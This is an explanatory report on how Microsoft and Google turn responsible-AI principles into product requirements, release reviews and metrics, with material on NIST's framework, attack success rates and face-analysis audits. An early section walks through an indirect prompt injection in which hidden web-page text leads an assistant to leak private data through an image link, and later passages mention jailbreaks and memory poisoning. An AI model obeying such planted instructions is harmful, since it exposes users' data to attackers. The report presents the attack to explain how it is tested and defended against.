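# How companies turn responsible-AI standards into product requirements, safeguards and published measurements

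## From a principle to a requirement, a safeguard and a number

Responsible AI refers to the practices and controls that organisations use to keep AI systems safe, fair and working as intended. At large technology companies, it mostly began with a page of principles. Google adopted its AI Principles in 2018, and its blog post *Responsible AI* describes the company as one of the first organisations to publish any. Microsoft had its own principles by 2019, when it wrote the first version of its internal rules based on them. Its six principles are fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Microsoft's web page *Principles and approach* states each in a single sentence, such as "AI systems should perform reliably and safely" for reliability and safety.

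Early critics objected, roughly, that hardly anyone would disagree with that sentence. It leaves open which failures count, how many are tolerable and who can stop a release, so it binds nobody and doesn't help an engineer decide whether an email assistant is ready to ship. Microsoft came to a similar view of its own position. It presented the 2022 edition of its Responsible AI Standard, the rulebook that turns its principles into requirements for product teams, as a step beyond "the high-level principles that have dominated the AI landscape". A company presenting a new rulebook has a reason to talk down what came before, but Microsoft (2022) also gives a practical reason in the Standard itself. Laws and norms had not caught up with the risks of AI, and product teams needed concrete guidance on what the principles meant and how to uphold them.

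### The chain, with one example

Turning a principle into something an outsider can check takes several stages. A requirement is a step or result that a product team must show before or after release. A runtime safeguard is a control that acts while people use the product, such as a filter or an approval step. A test measures how well the safeguard works, and the company publishes the result as a figure.

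Microsoft adds a layer of goals between its principles and its requirements. It divides accountability, for example, into goals that include impact assessment, data governance and human oversight, and attaches requirements to each one. For several goals, a team must choose its metrics, set the values the system should reach before release, run the evaluation and record the results. Microsoft therefore requires the team to have a threshold but largely lets it propose the level.

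Take "reliably and safely" and an assistant that reads web pages and email. One way it can fail is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions inside content that the assistant will read. Microsoft (2025) describes a typical attack:

1. A user asks the assistant to summarise a web page. The application joins the text of the page to the user's request and passes both to the language model as one input.
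2. The attacker has put instructions on the page, perhaps in white letters on a white background, and the model mistakes them for legitimate ones.
3. Following them, the model looks up something private, such as the user's earlier conversations, and writes an image link with that data packed into the web address.
4. The user's browser tries to load the image, and in doing so sends the data to the attacker's server. The user has clicked on nothing.

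A requirement drawn from the principle might, for example, tell teams to test before release whether instructions hidden in outside content can take control of the assistant. The safeguard could be a filter such as Prompt Shields, a classifier that Microsoft trained on known injection techniques in several languages and released to customers in March 2024. When the filter flags an input, the application has to block it or take some other defensive step. To test the filter, a team runs a collection of attacks with it on and calculates the share that get through, known as the attack success rate. A useful line in a public report would give that rate, the rate with the filter off, and the number and kind of attacks.

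Published accounts often leave out the number. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* describes how the company tested Copilot Cowork, an agent that carries out office tasks, against prompt injection and other risks. It reports "a higher degree of resistance" but gives no rate and no baseline. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) likewise claims gains against prompt injection for its Gemini 3 model without giving a figure. Both companies evidently ran tests, but a reader cannot tell from these passages whether one attack in ten succeeds or one in ten thousand.

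Even when the chain from principle to number is complete, the number covers only part of the principle. "Reliably and safely" also covers wrong medical advice, service failures and many other problems that an attack success rate doesn't measure.

### Attack success rate and false positive rate

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal:

attack success rate = successful attack attempts ÷ all attack attempts

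The hard part of calculating the rate is deciding what to count. Microsoft calls a prompt injection successful if the model follows the attacker's instructions, but it also points out that many such cases do no harm. Suppose the model obeys the hidden text and writes the image link, but the application refuses to load images from unknown addresses, so no data is stolen. A tester who counts obedience would record a successful attack, but one who counts stolen data would not. Two honest teams could therefore report quite different rates for the same product.

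The success rate also depends on the unit counted. Some testers report the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds, instead of the share of single attempts that succeed. In an invented example, a team runs 100 scenarios with ten attempts each, and 30 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. The rate per attempt is 3%, but if those 30 successes fall in 20 different scenarios, the rate per scenario is 20%. Repeated attempts also raise the chance of success in real use. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 1% and k = 100, this is about 63%.

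A filter that blocked everything would score a perfect 0% and make the product useless, so an attack success rate needs a companion:

false positive rate = harmless items wrongly flagged ÷ all harmless items

The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that a filter flags, so a small rate is easy to misread. If 100 of a million emails carry an injection, a filter that catches 95 of them with a false positive rate of 0.5% will also flag about 5,000 harmless emails, and fewer than one alert in fifty will be a real attack. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to flagged emails and how bad a missed attack would be. Microsoft made a similar choice when it tightened a filter on its image generator MAI-Image-1 to make worrying images of children less likely. The filter also blocked some harmless images, and Microsoft judged that acceptable. It did not publish the filter's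 detection rate or its false positive rate.

### The four functions of the NIST framework

Companies that wanted to describe all this work in public needed an outline, and many took one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST launched its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. At the launch, as Nextgov's *NIST Debuts Long-Anticipated AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) records, NIST's director Laurie Locascio said it would help organisations that already had AI principles "convert those principles into practice". The framework is voluntary. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) sorts the work into four functions:

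- **Govern** covers policies, roles, training and the general attitude to risk. According to NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, it runs through all of an organisation's risk management, while the other functions can apply to a particular system at a particular stage. For the email assistant, a rule on who must test for prompt injection belongs here.
- **Map** means working out what a system is for, who will use it, in what setting, and what could go wrong. The team would note that the assistant reads messages from strangers and can also send messages. By the end it should know enough for a first decision on whether to build the thing at all. Requirements also surface at this point; NIST's own example is "the system shall respect the privacy of its users".
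- **Measure** means testing for the risks on that map, before release and regularly afterwards. NIST also wants teams to write down the risks they cannot or will not measure.
- **Manage** means deciding what to do about the results. A team can reduce a risk, transfer it, avoid it or accept it, and should document whatever remains. Installing the filter is an act of management. So is releasing the assistant in the knowledge that 3% of test attacks still work.

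NIST states that these functions are neither a checklist nor a fixed sequence, and that organisations may pick the parts that suit them. The framework sets no pass mark, such as a maximum tolerable attack success rate. When a company reports that it aligns its work with NIST, readers learn how it has organised that work but very little about how well the work turned out. NIST is now revising the framework.

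Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) uses Govern, Map, Measure and Manage as section headings. The 2026 edition keeps them and adds a "Release" step for pre-release reviews and another step for work after release. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) has the same four-part outline. Its February 2026 report replaces that outline with seven layers of the company's own: research, policies and frameworks, testing, mitigation, launch review and reporting, monitoring and enforcement, and governance forums. Much of the content carries over, but readers who want to compare Google with Microsoft, or with its own 2025 report, now have to match up the parts themselves.

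### Activity, effectiveness and outcome

The numbers in such reports answer different questions, and it is easy to take one for another.

An activity measure counts work done. For example, Microsoft reports that it carried out pre-release reviews of nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026. An effectiveness measure is a test result showing how well a safeguard works under stated conditions, such as an attack success rate of 3% over 1,000 known attacks. An outcome measure records what happened to users or other people in real use. For prompt injection, the ideal would be something like the number of users who lost data per million sessions, but this is hard to collect because the victim of an invisible instruction may never notice it.

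The available outcome figures are much cruder. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, using the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. These counts are not adjusted for AI use, which was growing fast. Human editors select the cases, and English-language media and prominent incidents dominate. The rise probably reflects some mixture of more harm, more use and more reporting, but the counts alone do not show how much each contributed.

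A high activity count does not imply that the activity was effective. Those 2,500 reviews might have changed most of the products or almost none. Google's Content Adversarial Red Team, whose specialists deliberately try to make its systems produce harmful content, completed more than 350 exercises in 2025. If the team found few problems, the systems may be sturdy or the testers may have been unlucky, and if it found many, readers would also need to know how many Google fixed. Microsoft's documentation for Microsoft 365 Copilot distinguishes red teaming, which looks for risks, from the systematic measurement of those risks. Training totals are even weaker evidence of effectiveness. Microsoft lists responsible-AI training for nearly 20,000 engineers, policymakers and customers among its accomplishments, but it is hard to infer from attendance what any of them later built.

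A good effectiveness figure also does not guarantee a good outcome. Test results hold for the conditions of the test, and attackers can create different ones. Stanford HAI reports that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" ratings on the safety benchmark AILuminate under ordinary use, but that every model tested did worse when testers used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety rules. Outcomes depend on exposure as well. A weak filter may coincide with no harm if nobody attacks the product, while even a strong filter may regularly let some harmful content through when hundreds of millions of people use it.

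An absence of incidents also doesn't prove that the filter works. It could mean that a different control stopped the damage (such as a rule that the user must approve every outgoing email), that few people tried to get past the filter, or that nobody was looking for incidents. NIST's measure function has separate entries for checking that controls work, testing under conditions similar to real use, monitoring systems in production and collecting field data, though NIST does not use the terms activity, effectiveness and outcome. A company could do well on the first two entries and have almost nothing for the others.

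### Where the numbers appear

The kind of number a reader finds depends a good deal on the document. A model card describes one AI model. Researchers at Google proposed the format in a 2019 paper, with fields for intended and out-of-scope uses, metrics, evaluation and training data, results, and ethical considerations and caveats. Google compares its cards to nutrition labels and writes them for developers who build on a model and policy leaders who assess its safety.

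Strictly, a system card covers a model together with the filters, tools and instructions around it. The distinction between model and system matters for an attack success rate, because the same model can score very differently with and without a filter. Anthropic and OpenAI use the term more loosely for the long documents they publish alongside new models. Outside safety researchers and security staff at companies considering buying access read these documents closely. Microsoft's nearest equivalents are its application and platform cards, of which it published 20 between January 2026 and its 2026 report. They describe what a product can and cannot do and which precautions are left to customers.

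A company-wide transparency report covers a whole programme over a year, including its policies, committees, reviews and a few case studies. Google has published one annually since 2019, and Microsoft's 2026 edition is its third. Microsoft says its disclosures should serve regulators, customers and users. These reports tend to contain activity measures, because an attack success rate averaged over thousands of features would mean very little. The card for a particular product or model is a better place to check whether an assistant resists hidden instructions, though it may not include that result either. Stanford HAI finds that almost all leading developers publish scores on capability tests, but their reporting on responsible-AI benchmarks remains sparse.

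## Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard and its release reviews

Microsoft released the first version of its Responsible AI Standard internally in the autumn of 2019 and piloted it with ten engineering groups and two customer-facing teams. According to Microsoft (2021), the pilot teams liked the examples of how AI can cause trouble, but they sometimes struggled with the open-ended wording and asked for more concrete requirements and criteria, along with templates and tools. Critics had made much the same complaint about the principles.

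A group of researchers, engineers and policy experts then spent a year on a second version, which Microsoft released in June 2022. It appears to be the only version the company has published in full, apart from internal links, references and examples that it removed.

### Goals and requirements in the 2022 version

The 2022 version divides the six principles into 17 goals, each with a code, and most of the goals into numbered requirements.

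| Principle | Goals | Number of requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | A1 impact assessment; A2 oversight of significant adverse impacts; A3 fit for purpose; A4 data governance; A5 human oversight and control | 26 |
| Transparency | T1 intelligibility for decision-making; T2 communication to stakeholders; T3 disclosure of AI interaction | 14 |
| Fairness | F1 quality of service; F2 allocation of resources and opportunities; F3 less stereotyping, demeaning and erasing output | 25 |
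| Reliability and safety | RS1 reliability and safety guidance; RS2 failures and remediations; RS3 monitoring, feedback and evaluation | 22 |
| Privacy and security | PS1 privacy; PS2 security | None of its own |
| Inclusiveness | I1 accessibility | None of its own |

Nine of the goals apply to every AI system. The rest apply only under certain conditions. F2, for instance, covers only systems whose output directly affects who gets resources or opportunities in areas such as finance, employment, housing and healthcare. The goals for privacy, security and accessibility have no requirements of their own because they refer teams to separate company policies.

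Microsoft also tags many requirements with follow-up steps. One tag means the team must record the result in the impact assessment, which covers a system's uses, the people affected, and its likely benefits and harms. Another means the result must go in a Transparency Note, a public document for customers of a platform service. A third marks tests that the team must repeat after release.

Goal A1 is the simplest to follow. A team must complete an impact assessment early, typically while it is still defining the product. It must submit the assessment to named reviewers and get all the required approvals before development starts. It must then update the assessment at least once a year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before each new release stage. A1 is easy to audit from inside the company because an auditor only has to check whether the team completed these steps on time. The requirements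 are much less specific about how good the assessment must be.

Goal F1 takes more work. It calls for a similar quality of service across demographic groups, and Microsoft modelled its steps on an effort to improve speech recognition that had served some Black speakers badly. For a dictation tool, the steps would run roughly as follows:

1. Identify the groups at risk of worse service, including combinations such as older speakers with a regional accent.
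2. Check how well the data covers those groups, and collect more where it falls short.
3. Choose the metrics, the parts of the system to test and the test data.
4. Set release criteria for each metric: any minimum that all groups should reach, and the largest acceptable difference between groups.
5. Run the test, then rework the training data, features or algorithm to help the groups that do worst.
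6. Write down any "justifiable factors" behind the remaining gaps, such as background noise.
7. Tell customers which groups may still get worse service, and why.

Step 4 can determine whether a product passes. Suppose the tool gets 6% of words wrong for one group and 10% for another. The absolute difference is 4 percentage points, but the second group's error rate is 67% higher than the first's. The product would pass if the team allowed an absolute difference of 5 points, but fail if it allowed a relative difference of only 25%. Microsoft accepts either kind of limit. The word "any" also matters, because a team that sets no minimum cannot fail to meet one.

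Missing the target does not automatically stop a release. The team must rework the design "to pursue the goals of" better performance and smaller gaps, with a lawyer's advice on the trade-offs, and then explain and disclose any remaining shortfall. There is a reasonable case for this, since some gaps may be impossible to close in time and withholding a product could also hurt the group it serves less well. But disclosure is a weak remedy when the customer who reads the Transparency Note is an employer or a call centre and the person the tool mishears never sees it.

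### The impact assessment template

Microsoft (2022) published a five-part template alongside the Standard. The guide to filling it in (Microsoft, 2022) uses the example of an imaginary hospital system called HEROS, which predicts how long surgery patients will stay so that staff can allocate beds and plan nurses' shifts.

1. The first part covers basic information. The team enters the system's name, the authors and reviewers, planned release dates, and a plain description of what it is building and why. It then lists current and planned features, related systems, countries and languages, how the system will reach users, and each intended use. An intended use specifies who will use the system, for what, and where. HEROS has two, one for beds and one for shifts.
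2. The team repeats the second part for every intended use. It explains why the system will solve the problem, and it lists the people affected, with possible benefits and harms for each. It names those who will oversee the system, those who will make decisions with it, and those whom the decisions concern, as well as the groups that need attention under the fairness goals. Four multiple-choice questions follow, on how proven the technology is, how complex the task is, what role humans play, and how predictable the setting is. The options for the human role range from troubleshooting after an alert to approving every output.
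3. The third part deals with what could go wrong: uses that law or company policy restricts, uses the team has not designed for, known limitations, predictable failures and misuse. For HEROS, one unsupported use is an insurer refusing to pay for a stay that ran longer than predicted. The part ends with three questions that decide whether the system needs a Sensitive Use review.
4. The fourth part describes what data the system needs and whether existing data sets are suitable.
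5. In the last part, the team gathers all the harms into one table, matches each with a goal from the Standard where it can, and gives its first ideas for reducing them. It marks which goals apply, explains any exclusions, and collects signatures.

The form's main value is probably that it makes a team think about people who will never use the product, such as a patient whose insurer gets hold of a prediction. Most of the boxes take free text, and no formula turns the answers into a decision. A reviewer signs to confirm that the document "benefitted from collaborative work and different expertise within the team", but this signature does not certify that the remaining harms are acceptable. The team also gets approvals from its own organisation.

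### Additions from 2023 to 2025

Microsoft wrote the 2022 version of its standard before chatbots such as ChatGPT became popular, and in 2023 it formalised a set of requirements for generative AI. Microsoft's *Responsible use of AI overview* describes a pattern close to NIST's map, measure and manage functions, plus a plan for operating the system. According to Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the company also began requiring published answers to common questions about responsible AI in 2023 for applications such as its Copilots. Transparency Notes had covered the platform services that developers build on, but many Copilot users are not developers.

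Microsoft expanded its rules and guidance as its products gained new abilities. In 2024 it added policies for developing and deploying models, partly to prepare for the European Union's AI Act, and drafted guidance on audio, image editing and agents. By the end of 2025 its guidance also covered persistent memory and computer-use agents, which operate software on a user's behalf. A one-off test can easily miss attacks on memory, because an attacker who gets an assistant to store false information today may influence its answers weeks later.

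Microsoft describes this advice as guidance given before formal policy. In 2025, its Office of Responsible AI launched an Emerging Technologies programme to produce more of it. A team building a computer-use agent in 2024 may therefore have had guidance on that technology before there was a specific rule for it, although the general requirements applied throughout.

Microsoft has a separate policy for very capable models, the Frontier Governance Framework. As published in February 2025, it tracked whether a model could give significant help with weapons of mass destruction or major cyberattacks, or could carry out expert-level tasks on its own. Microsoft can release a low- or medium-risk model with appropriate safeguards, but a high- or critical-risk model needs further review and mitigation first. Microsoft commits to pausing development and deployment if it cannot reduce a risk sufficiently.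 This is closer to a stop rule than anything in F1, though Microsoft still judges what is sufficient. The company updated the framework in early 2026 to clarify how it tracks harmful manipulation and loss of control.

By then a product team might have had to consult the Standard, the generative AI requirements, several pieces of guidance and one or more standalone policies. Microsoft had introduced an internal workflow tool to gather the Standard's requirements in one place. The tool helped with the paperwork, but the rules were still spread across separate documents.

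### The 2026 redesign

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes a rebuilt Standard. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams worked on it, and the company reviewed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws in the process. The new version has a Developer Chapter for the AI that Microsoft builds, including custom systems for particular customers, and a Deployer Chapter for applications it gets from other companies.

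The Developer Chapter sets different requirements for models, platform services and applications. Customers use the tools in a platform service such as Foundry to build their own AI products, while an application such as Microsoft 365 Copilot goes straight to users. The division makes sense because teams at each layer know different things. A team that trains a model can filter its training data but may not know whether a customer will use the model for bedtime stories or medical advice. Agents have no separate layer because models, platforms and applications can all contribute to what an agent does.

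Microsoft also divides the requirements into core and scenario requirements. Core requirements apply to everything in a given layer. The first is to "know" the technology, which means working out whether its abilities or uses call for additional assessment. Scenario requirements apply only in particular cases, such as frontier models, agents or emotionally sensitive conversations. Microsoft can add or revise a scenario without rewriting the core, which should shorten the delay between a new ability appearing and a formal rule covering it.

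The new Sensitive Interactions Policy is one such set of scenario requirements. It applies to AI that combines open-ended conversation with memory and personalisation across sessions, and addresses the risk that users become emotionally attached. Teams must use techniques to prevent "anthropomorphic behavior", set boundaries that help users avoid "emotional entanglement", and provide stronger safeguards for young people. In Microsoft's consumer products, the safeguards include instructions to the model, classifiers, predefined responses to signs of self-harm, age-based access limits and parental controls.

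It is hard to tell from this description what would count as a failure, such as whether a chatbot would break the rule by telling a user that it had missed them. Microsoft gives no metric or limit, though a test could, for example, count how often the product claims to have feelings across several hundred long conversations. One reason may be that good measures barely exist yet. The company is working with academics and others through MLCommons, an industry group that builds benchmarks, and they are still discussing how to define these risks and measure the effect of safeguards. Commercial pressure may also work against the rule. Microsoft built the voice feature of its consumer Copilot in 2024 to make conversation more natural, and a more natural voice could make it easier to treat the software as a person.

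The Deployer Chapter is the first part of the Standard to set rules for using other companies' AI applications, whether Microsoft gives them to its employees or offers them to the public through its websites and products. A team first checks the developer's documentation for the application's intended uses, limitations and likely misuse. It evaluates the risks of its planned use, reduces them where appropriate, and records the remaining risk and its reasons for going ahead. It then trains the people who will supervise the application, monitors it, prepares for incidents and tells users about its limits, though much of the process depends on how candid the developer has been.

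Microsoft illustrates its practice as a deployer with four examples, but all of them involve its own products, to which the Developer Chapter applies. The figures in these examples mostly concern usefulness, such as human resources teams handling 20% more cases with Copilot. One practice comes close to a hard limit. The team behind a customer-service agent called Ask Microsoft runs automated tests of safety and of whether answers rest on source material, and halts deployment if the results fall below its quality bars, which Microsoft does not specify.

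As of early December 2026, Microsoft does not appear to have published the text of the new Standard. The annual report, the announcement, Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), and the web summary of Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describe its structure, but none reproduces its requirements or shows which of the 87 from 2022 remain. The public Frontier Governance Framework is a partial exception, because Microsoft intends the Standard's requirements for models to lead teams to the same expectations.

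### How a product gets through review

Pre-release review is a check by people outside the product team before an AI product or feature ships. At Microsoft, it now begins with a short set of factual questions. The system applies rules to the answers to estimate the level of risk, then automatically assigns the product a set of requirements. Microsoft has not published the questions, but a hypothetical example is "Can the product send a message without a person approving it?" Because the answer can be checked, a team would find it harder to avoid extra work than if it were asked whether its product is high-risk. Automatic assignment also helps employees who know little about AI risk. It can go wrong if the rules overlook a new kind of product or a team answers carelessly. Microsoft has added quality checks on the process but has not reported how many errors they find.

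Riskier products go to a Sensitive Use review. Any one of three triggers is enough:

- The system could have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, for example by setting priorities for access to healthcare.
- It could cause significant physical or psychological injury, as a faulty safety alert in a factory might.
- It could restrict or undermine human rights, as cameras with computer vision might if they discouraged people from assembling in public.

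Microsoft's Sensitive Use category is broad. Foreseeable misuse counts as well as intended use, and the HEROS team in Microsoft's guide concludes that all five uses it thought of are sensitive. Microsoft also sent Copilot Cowork, its agent for office tasks, to Sensitive Use review because of its agentic abilities, which the three triggers do not mention. That was arguably prudent, but it suggests that Microsoft applies the category beyond its published criteria.

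Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes an earlier form of the process, in which an employee submitted the case through a central tool. A responsible AI champion, a colleague with special training and duties in this area, gathered the facts with the Office of Responsible AI and looked for precedents. If they found none, or the case needed more expertise, it went to a working group of Aether, the company's expert advisory committee on AI. The Office now has a dedicated team with backgrounds in engineering, law, social science and other fields, and it can call on a wider panel of specialists. Reviews produce product-specific requirements that often go beyond the general Standard.

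One release review that led to product requirements covered Smart Impression, a tool that drafts the summary at the end of a radiology report. The main risk the reviewers identified was a draft that doesn't match the radiologist's findings, for example because it adds a finding, omits one or leaves out its location. To meet the review team's requirements, the developers left the tool off by default and blocked drafts from being filed in a patient's record without a radiologist's approval. They also added a feedback channel and documentation for customers. A private preview covered 40,000 reports by more than 100 radiologists.

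Microsoft reports that by the end of the later public preview, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged and almost three quarters with at most minor edits. These figures are good evidence that radiologists found the tool useful, but much weaker evidence that it is safe, because a busy radiologist can accept a draft with a mistake in it. The developers measured mismatches between drafts and findings, but Microsoft does not give the rate or a comparison with reports written without the tool.

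A review can also lead Microsoft to refuse a request. The company turned down a California police department that wanted real-time face recognition on body and dashboard cameras, because it judged the use premature. Microsoft says it set this limit in 2018, before the first version of the Standard.

The Office of Responsible AI defines a separate category of Restricted Uses and updates the list from time to time. Under the 2022 Standard, a team whose product falls into this category must follow the limits specific to that use, which may not amount to a ban. Under the stricter 2026 Deployer Chapter, deployments in restricted categories "cannot proceed". The 2022 Standard refers to the list without including it, so its readers can't tell which uses are restricted.

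### Who decides

Product divisions do most of the work. Champions advise teams and, according to Microsoft, review their impact assessments. A division lead coordinates the champions, and a corporate vice president is accountable for the division's compliance. The Office of Responsible AI writes the policies, runs the Sensitive Use programme and advises on legal requirements.

The Responsible AI Council sits above them. Its members are corporate vice presidents from across the business, including engineering and sales. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, lead the council's quarterly meetings. The company also reports to its board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee and asks for the committee's guidance. A board committee can press for more resources or better reporting, but is unlikely to examine individual features.

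This arrangement brings responsible AI concerns to people with real power over products. The drawback is that many of them also have products to ship. A vice president who answers for a division's compliance also sits on the council that oversees compliance across the company. Testing is also only partly independent of product teams. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which is independent, attacks the highest-risk systems, but product teams generally do the manual red teaming of other systems themselves, subject to review before launch.

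The public documents don't make clear who prevails if a division wants to release something and the Office objects. Under the 2022 Standard, unresolved issues go to the Office, and the Council could presumably settle a dispute from there. Employees who think a decision was wrong can also use Microsoft's whistleblower policy, which the company recently updated to cover concerns about AI.

### Thresholds and discretion

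The 2022 Standard contains no numerical performance threshold that applies across products. Its fixed numbers are for timing, such as updating the impact assessment every year. The Standard also requires a Transparency Note for platform services offered to outside customers, and it requires a system that could pass for a human to tell people that it is AI unless this is obvious. For most questions of quality and safety, however, the team sets the threshold, and the consequences of missing it vary.

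| Goal | Level the team must set | What follows from a miss |
|---|---|---|
| F1, quality of service | Any minimum for all groups, and a maximum difference between groups | Rework the design, explain remaining gaps and tell customers |
| F3, stereotyping and similar output | None | Rework the design and tell customers about the risk |
| RS1, reliability and safety | Acceptable error rates under stated conditions | Work on the failures; if the criteria remain out of reach, reassess the intended uses and update the documentation |
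| A5, human oversight | Criteria for whether people can supervise the system in realistic conditions | Agree a plan with reviewers for managing the gap until the team can close it |
| A3, fit for purpose | Criteria for performance and types of error | If evidence does not support a use, stop promoting it and warn customers, close the gap, or discontinue the system |

F3 has no release criteria. Microsoft explains in a note to teams that methods for reducing stereotyping were less advanced than methods for reducing differences in service. Other requirements specify only a process. Under RS2, for example, a team must document how long it would take to withdraw a faulty system everywhere, but there is no maximum, so a plan that takes a month could satisfy the wording.

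There is a fairly strong case for letting teams choose their own release criteria. An error rate that is harmless in a spelling checker could be dangerous in HEROS, and a single company-wide figure would be too strict for one or too lax for the other. But this means a team with a launch date also sets the criteria its own product must meet. Reviewers must approve the impact assessment before development, but the 2022 text does not require them to approve the release criteria. They have a defined role mainly when a product misses its criteria, and even then the usual result is a plan, so the product may still ship with a known gap. For some Sensitive Uses with stricter quality demands, the Office of Responsible AI decides how to proceed, and the criteria may change. Later review procedures may have tightened this, and Microsoft reports that assessors examined the test results for its recent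 image models at every release checkpoint.

Outsiders can check little of this. They can see whether a product has public documentation, whether it discloses that it is AI, and whether an agent asks before it sends an email. They normally cannot see the impact assessment, the team's thresholds, the full test results or the exceptions that reviewers granted. An auditor who certifies the company's management system may see more, but does not publish those records for each product.

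Even the public documents can be hard to interpret. If a Transparency Note lists no group that receives worse service, the team may have tested carefully and met its targets, or it may have set a generous limit, left an affected group out of its evaluation, or failed to report a gap it found. Readers would need the team's criteria and results to know which. The 2022 Standard requires the team to document both but doesn't require it to publish them in full.

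## Face analysis, speech recognition and image generation at Microsoft

Outsiders cannot see a Microsoft team's release criteria, but they can sometimes test the finished product. In the spring of 2017, two researchers tested a feature of Microsoft's Face service that labelled the person in a photograph as male or female. Developers build the service into their own software. The test took place more than two years before Microsoft released the first version of its Standard.

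### Two outside audits of face analysis

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested this feature alongside similar ones from IBM and Face++, the face analysis service of the Chinese company Megvii. Gebru worked at Microsoft Research when the paper came out, so the audit came from outside the product team but not entirely from outside the company.

In two existing test sets, about 80% and 86% of the people had lighter skin, so a service could score well on them while failing often on darker faces. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. They chose these countries for their range of skin tones and their high share of women in parliament. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale, which the researchers split into a lighter and a darker half.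 They ran the portraits through each service and counted the errors for each combination of skin type and gender.

Microsoft's overall error rate was 6.3%, the lowest of the three systems tested. It misclassified none of the lighter-skinned men, 1.7% of the lighter-skinned women and 6.0% of the darker-skinned men, but 20.8% of the darker-skinned women. Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the photographs but accounted for roughly 70% of Microsoft's mistakes. Reviewers who checked only the overall error rate before launch would not have seen this disparity.

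Picture quality could have explained the gap, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. The researchers therefore looked at South Africa separately, where the portraits were consistent and the members had a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's service misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and nobody else, so poor photographs are unlikely to explain the gap. Skin colour may not be the only cause, because the training data may also have lacked certain face shapes or ways of presenting as a woman.

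The auditors sent the three companies the paper in December 2017, with the company names removed, and published the names in February 2018. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and added Amazon and Kairos, a smaller face recognition company. They reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

| Service | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same, August 2018 | Gap between best- and worst-served groups, 2017 | Same, August 2018 |
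|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 31.4 points |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 22.5 points |

Microsoft had released its update in June 2018, about six months after the auditors' first message. It said it had broadened its training and test data, collected new data focused on skin tone, gender and age, and made its classifier more precise. It also said it had cut errors for people with darker skin "by up to 20 times" and for all women by nine times, but it gave no error rates. A 20-fold cut could mean a fall from 20% to 1%, or from 2% to 0.1%. The outside audit did report error rates, and on its photographs the rate for darker-skinned women fell by a factor of about 14.

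The timing suggests that the audit caused the improvement, and Microsoft's announcement acknowledged the criticism and pointed readers to the Gender Shades project. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody had run the same test on them in 2017 and they might have been improving too. The companies may also have tuned their services to this particular test. The auditors had not given them the photographs, but *Gender Shades* contains enough detail to rebuild the set.

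IBM rebuilt its face-analysis software and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini found 17.0%. IBM's figure seems to be lower mainly because it counted only the cases in which its software was at least 99% confident. Excluding harder cases in this way can greatly reduce the error rate a company reports.

The result also covers only gender classification, and a company can fix its gender classifier without fixing errors in verification, which checks whether two photographs show the same person. When NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms in 2019, false matches in verification were 10 to 100 times more common for African American and Asian faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

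### The 2022 decisions on faces and voices

In June 2022, Microsoft published the second version of its Standard and announced that it would retire the gender feature it had repaired four years earlier, along with the features that inferred emotional state, age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup. It closed these features to new customers on 21 June 2022 and gave existing customers until 30 June 2023 to stop using them.

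Microsoft explained its decision on emotions in the most detail. Experts inside and outside the company had pointed out that scientists do not agree on what emotions are. They also doubted that a link between facial expression and feeling would hold across uses, regions and groups of people, and they worried about privacy. Microsoft also feared that customers could use predictions of any of the sensitive attributes to stereotype people, discriminate against them or unfairly deny them services.

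Lowering the error rate would not resolve these objections. Even a very accurate gender classifier could help a customer discriminate, and an emotion classifier's accuracy is hard to measure without an agreed right answer. Microsoft's 2022 decision was about whether to sell the labels at all, whereas the audits had shown who was getting wrong ones.

Microsoft presents the retirements as part of bringing the Face service into line with the Standard, and it links the decision on emotion recognition to the goal that a system must be fit for its purpose. But it also says that its experience with these products informed the Standard. The rule and the decision therefore probably developed together, which makes it hard to tell how much of the change the Standard caused.

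Microsoft withdrew these features from general sale but kept them for what it calls controlled accessibility scenarios. It named Seeing AI, its app for blind and partially sighted people, as one product that would continue to use them. A blind person may well want to know roughly how old a speaker is or whether they are smiling.

Microsoft restricted access to face recognition. Customers had to apply and describe their intended use before they could verify that two faces match or identify a person from a set of known faces. Anyone could still detect a face, or check whether the person wears glasses, without applying. Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for Facial Recognition* (2022) put celebrity recognition under the same restriction, along with Speaker Recognition, which identifies people by voice, and the professional version of Custom Neural Voice.

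Microsoft modeled its restrictions on face analysis after its controls on Custom Neural Voice, which produces a synthetic copy of a real person's voice. The technology is useful in advertising and accessibility, but it can also be used for fraud. After a Sensitive Use review, Microsoft limited who could buy it, defined acceptable uses and built in technical checks to help ensure that the speaker takes part in making the copy.

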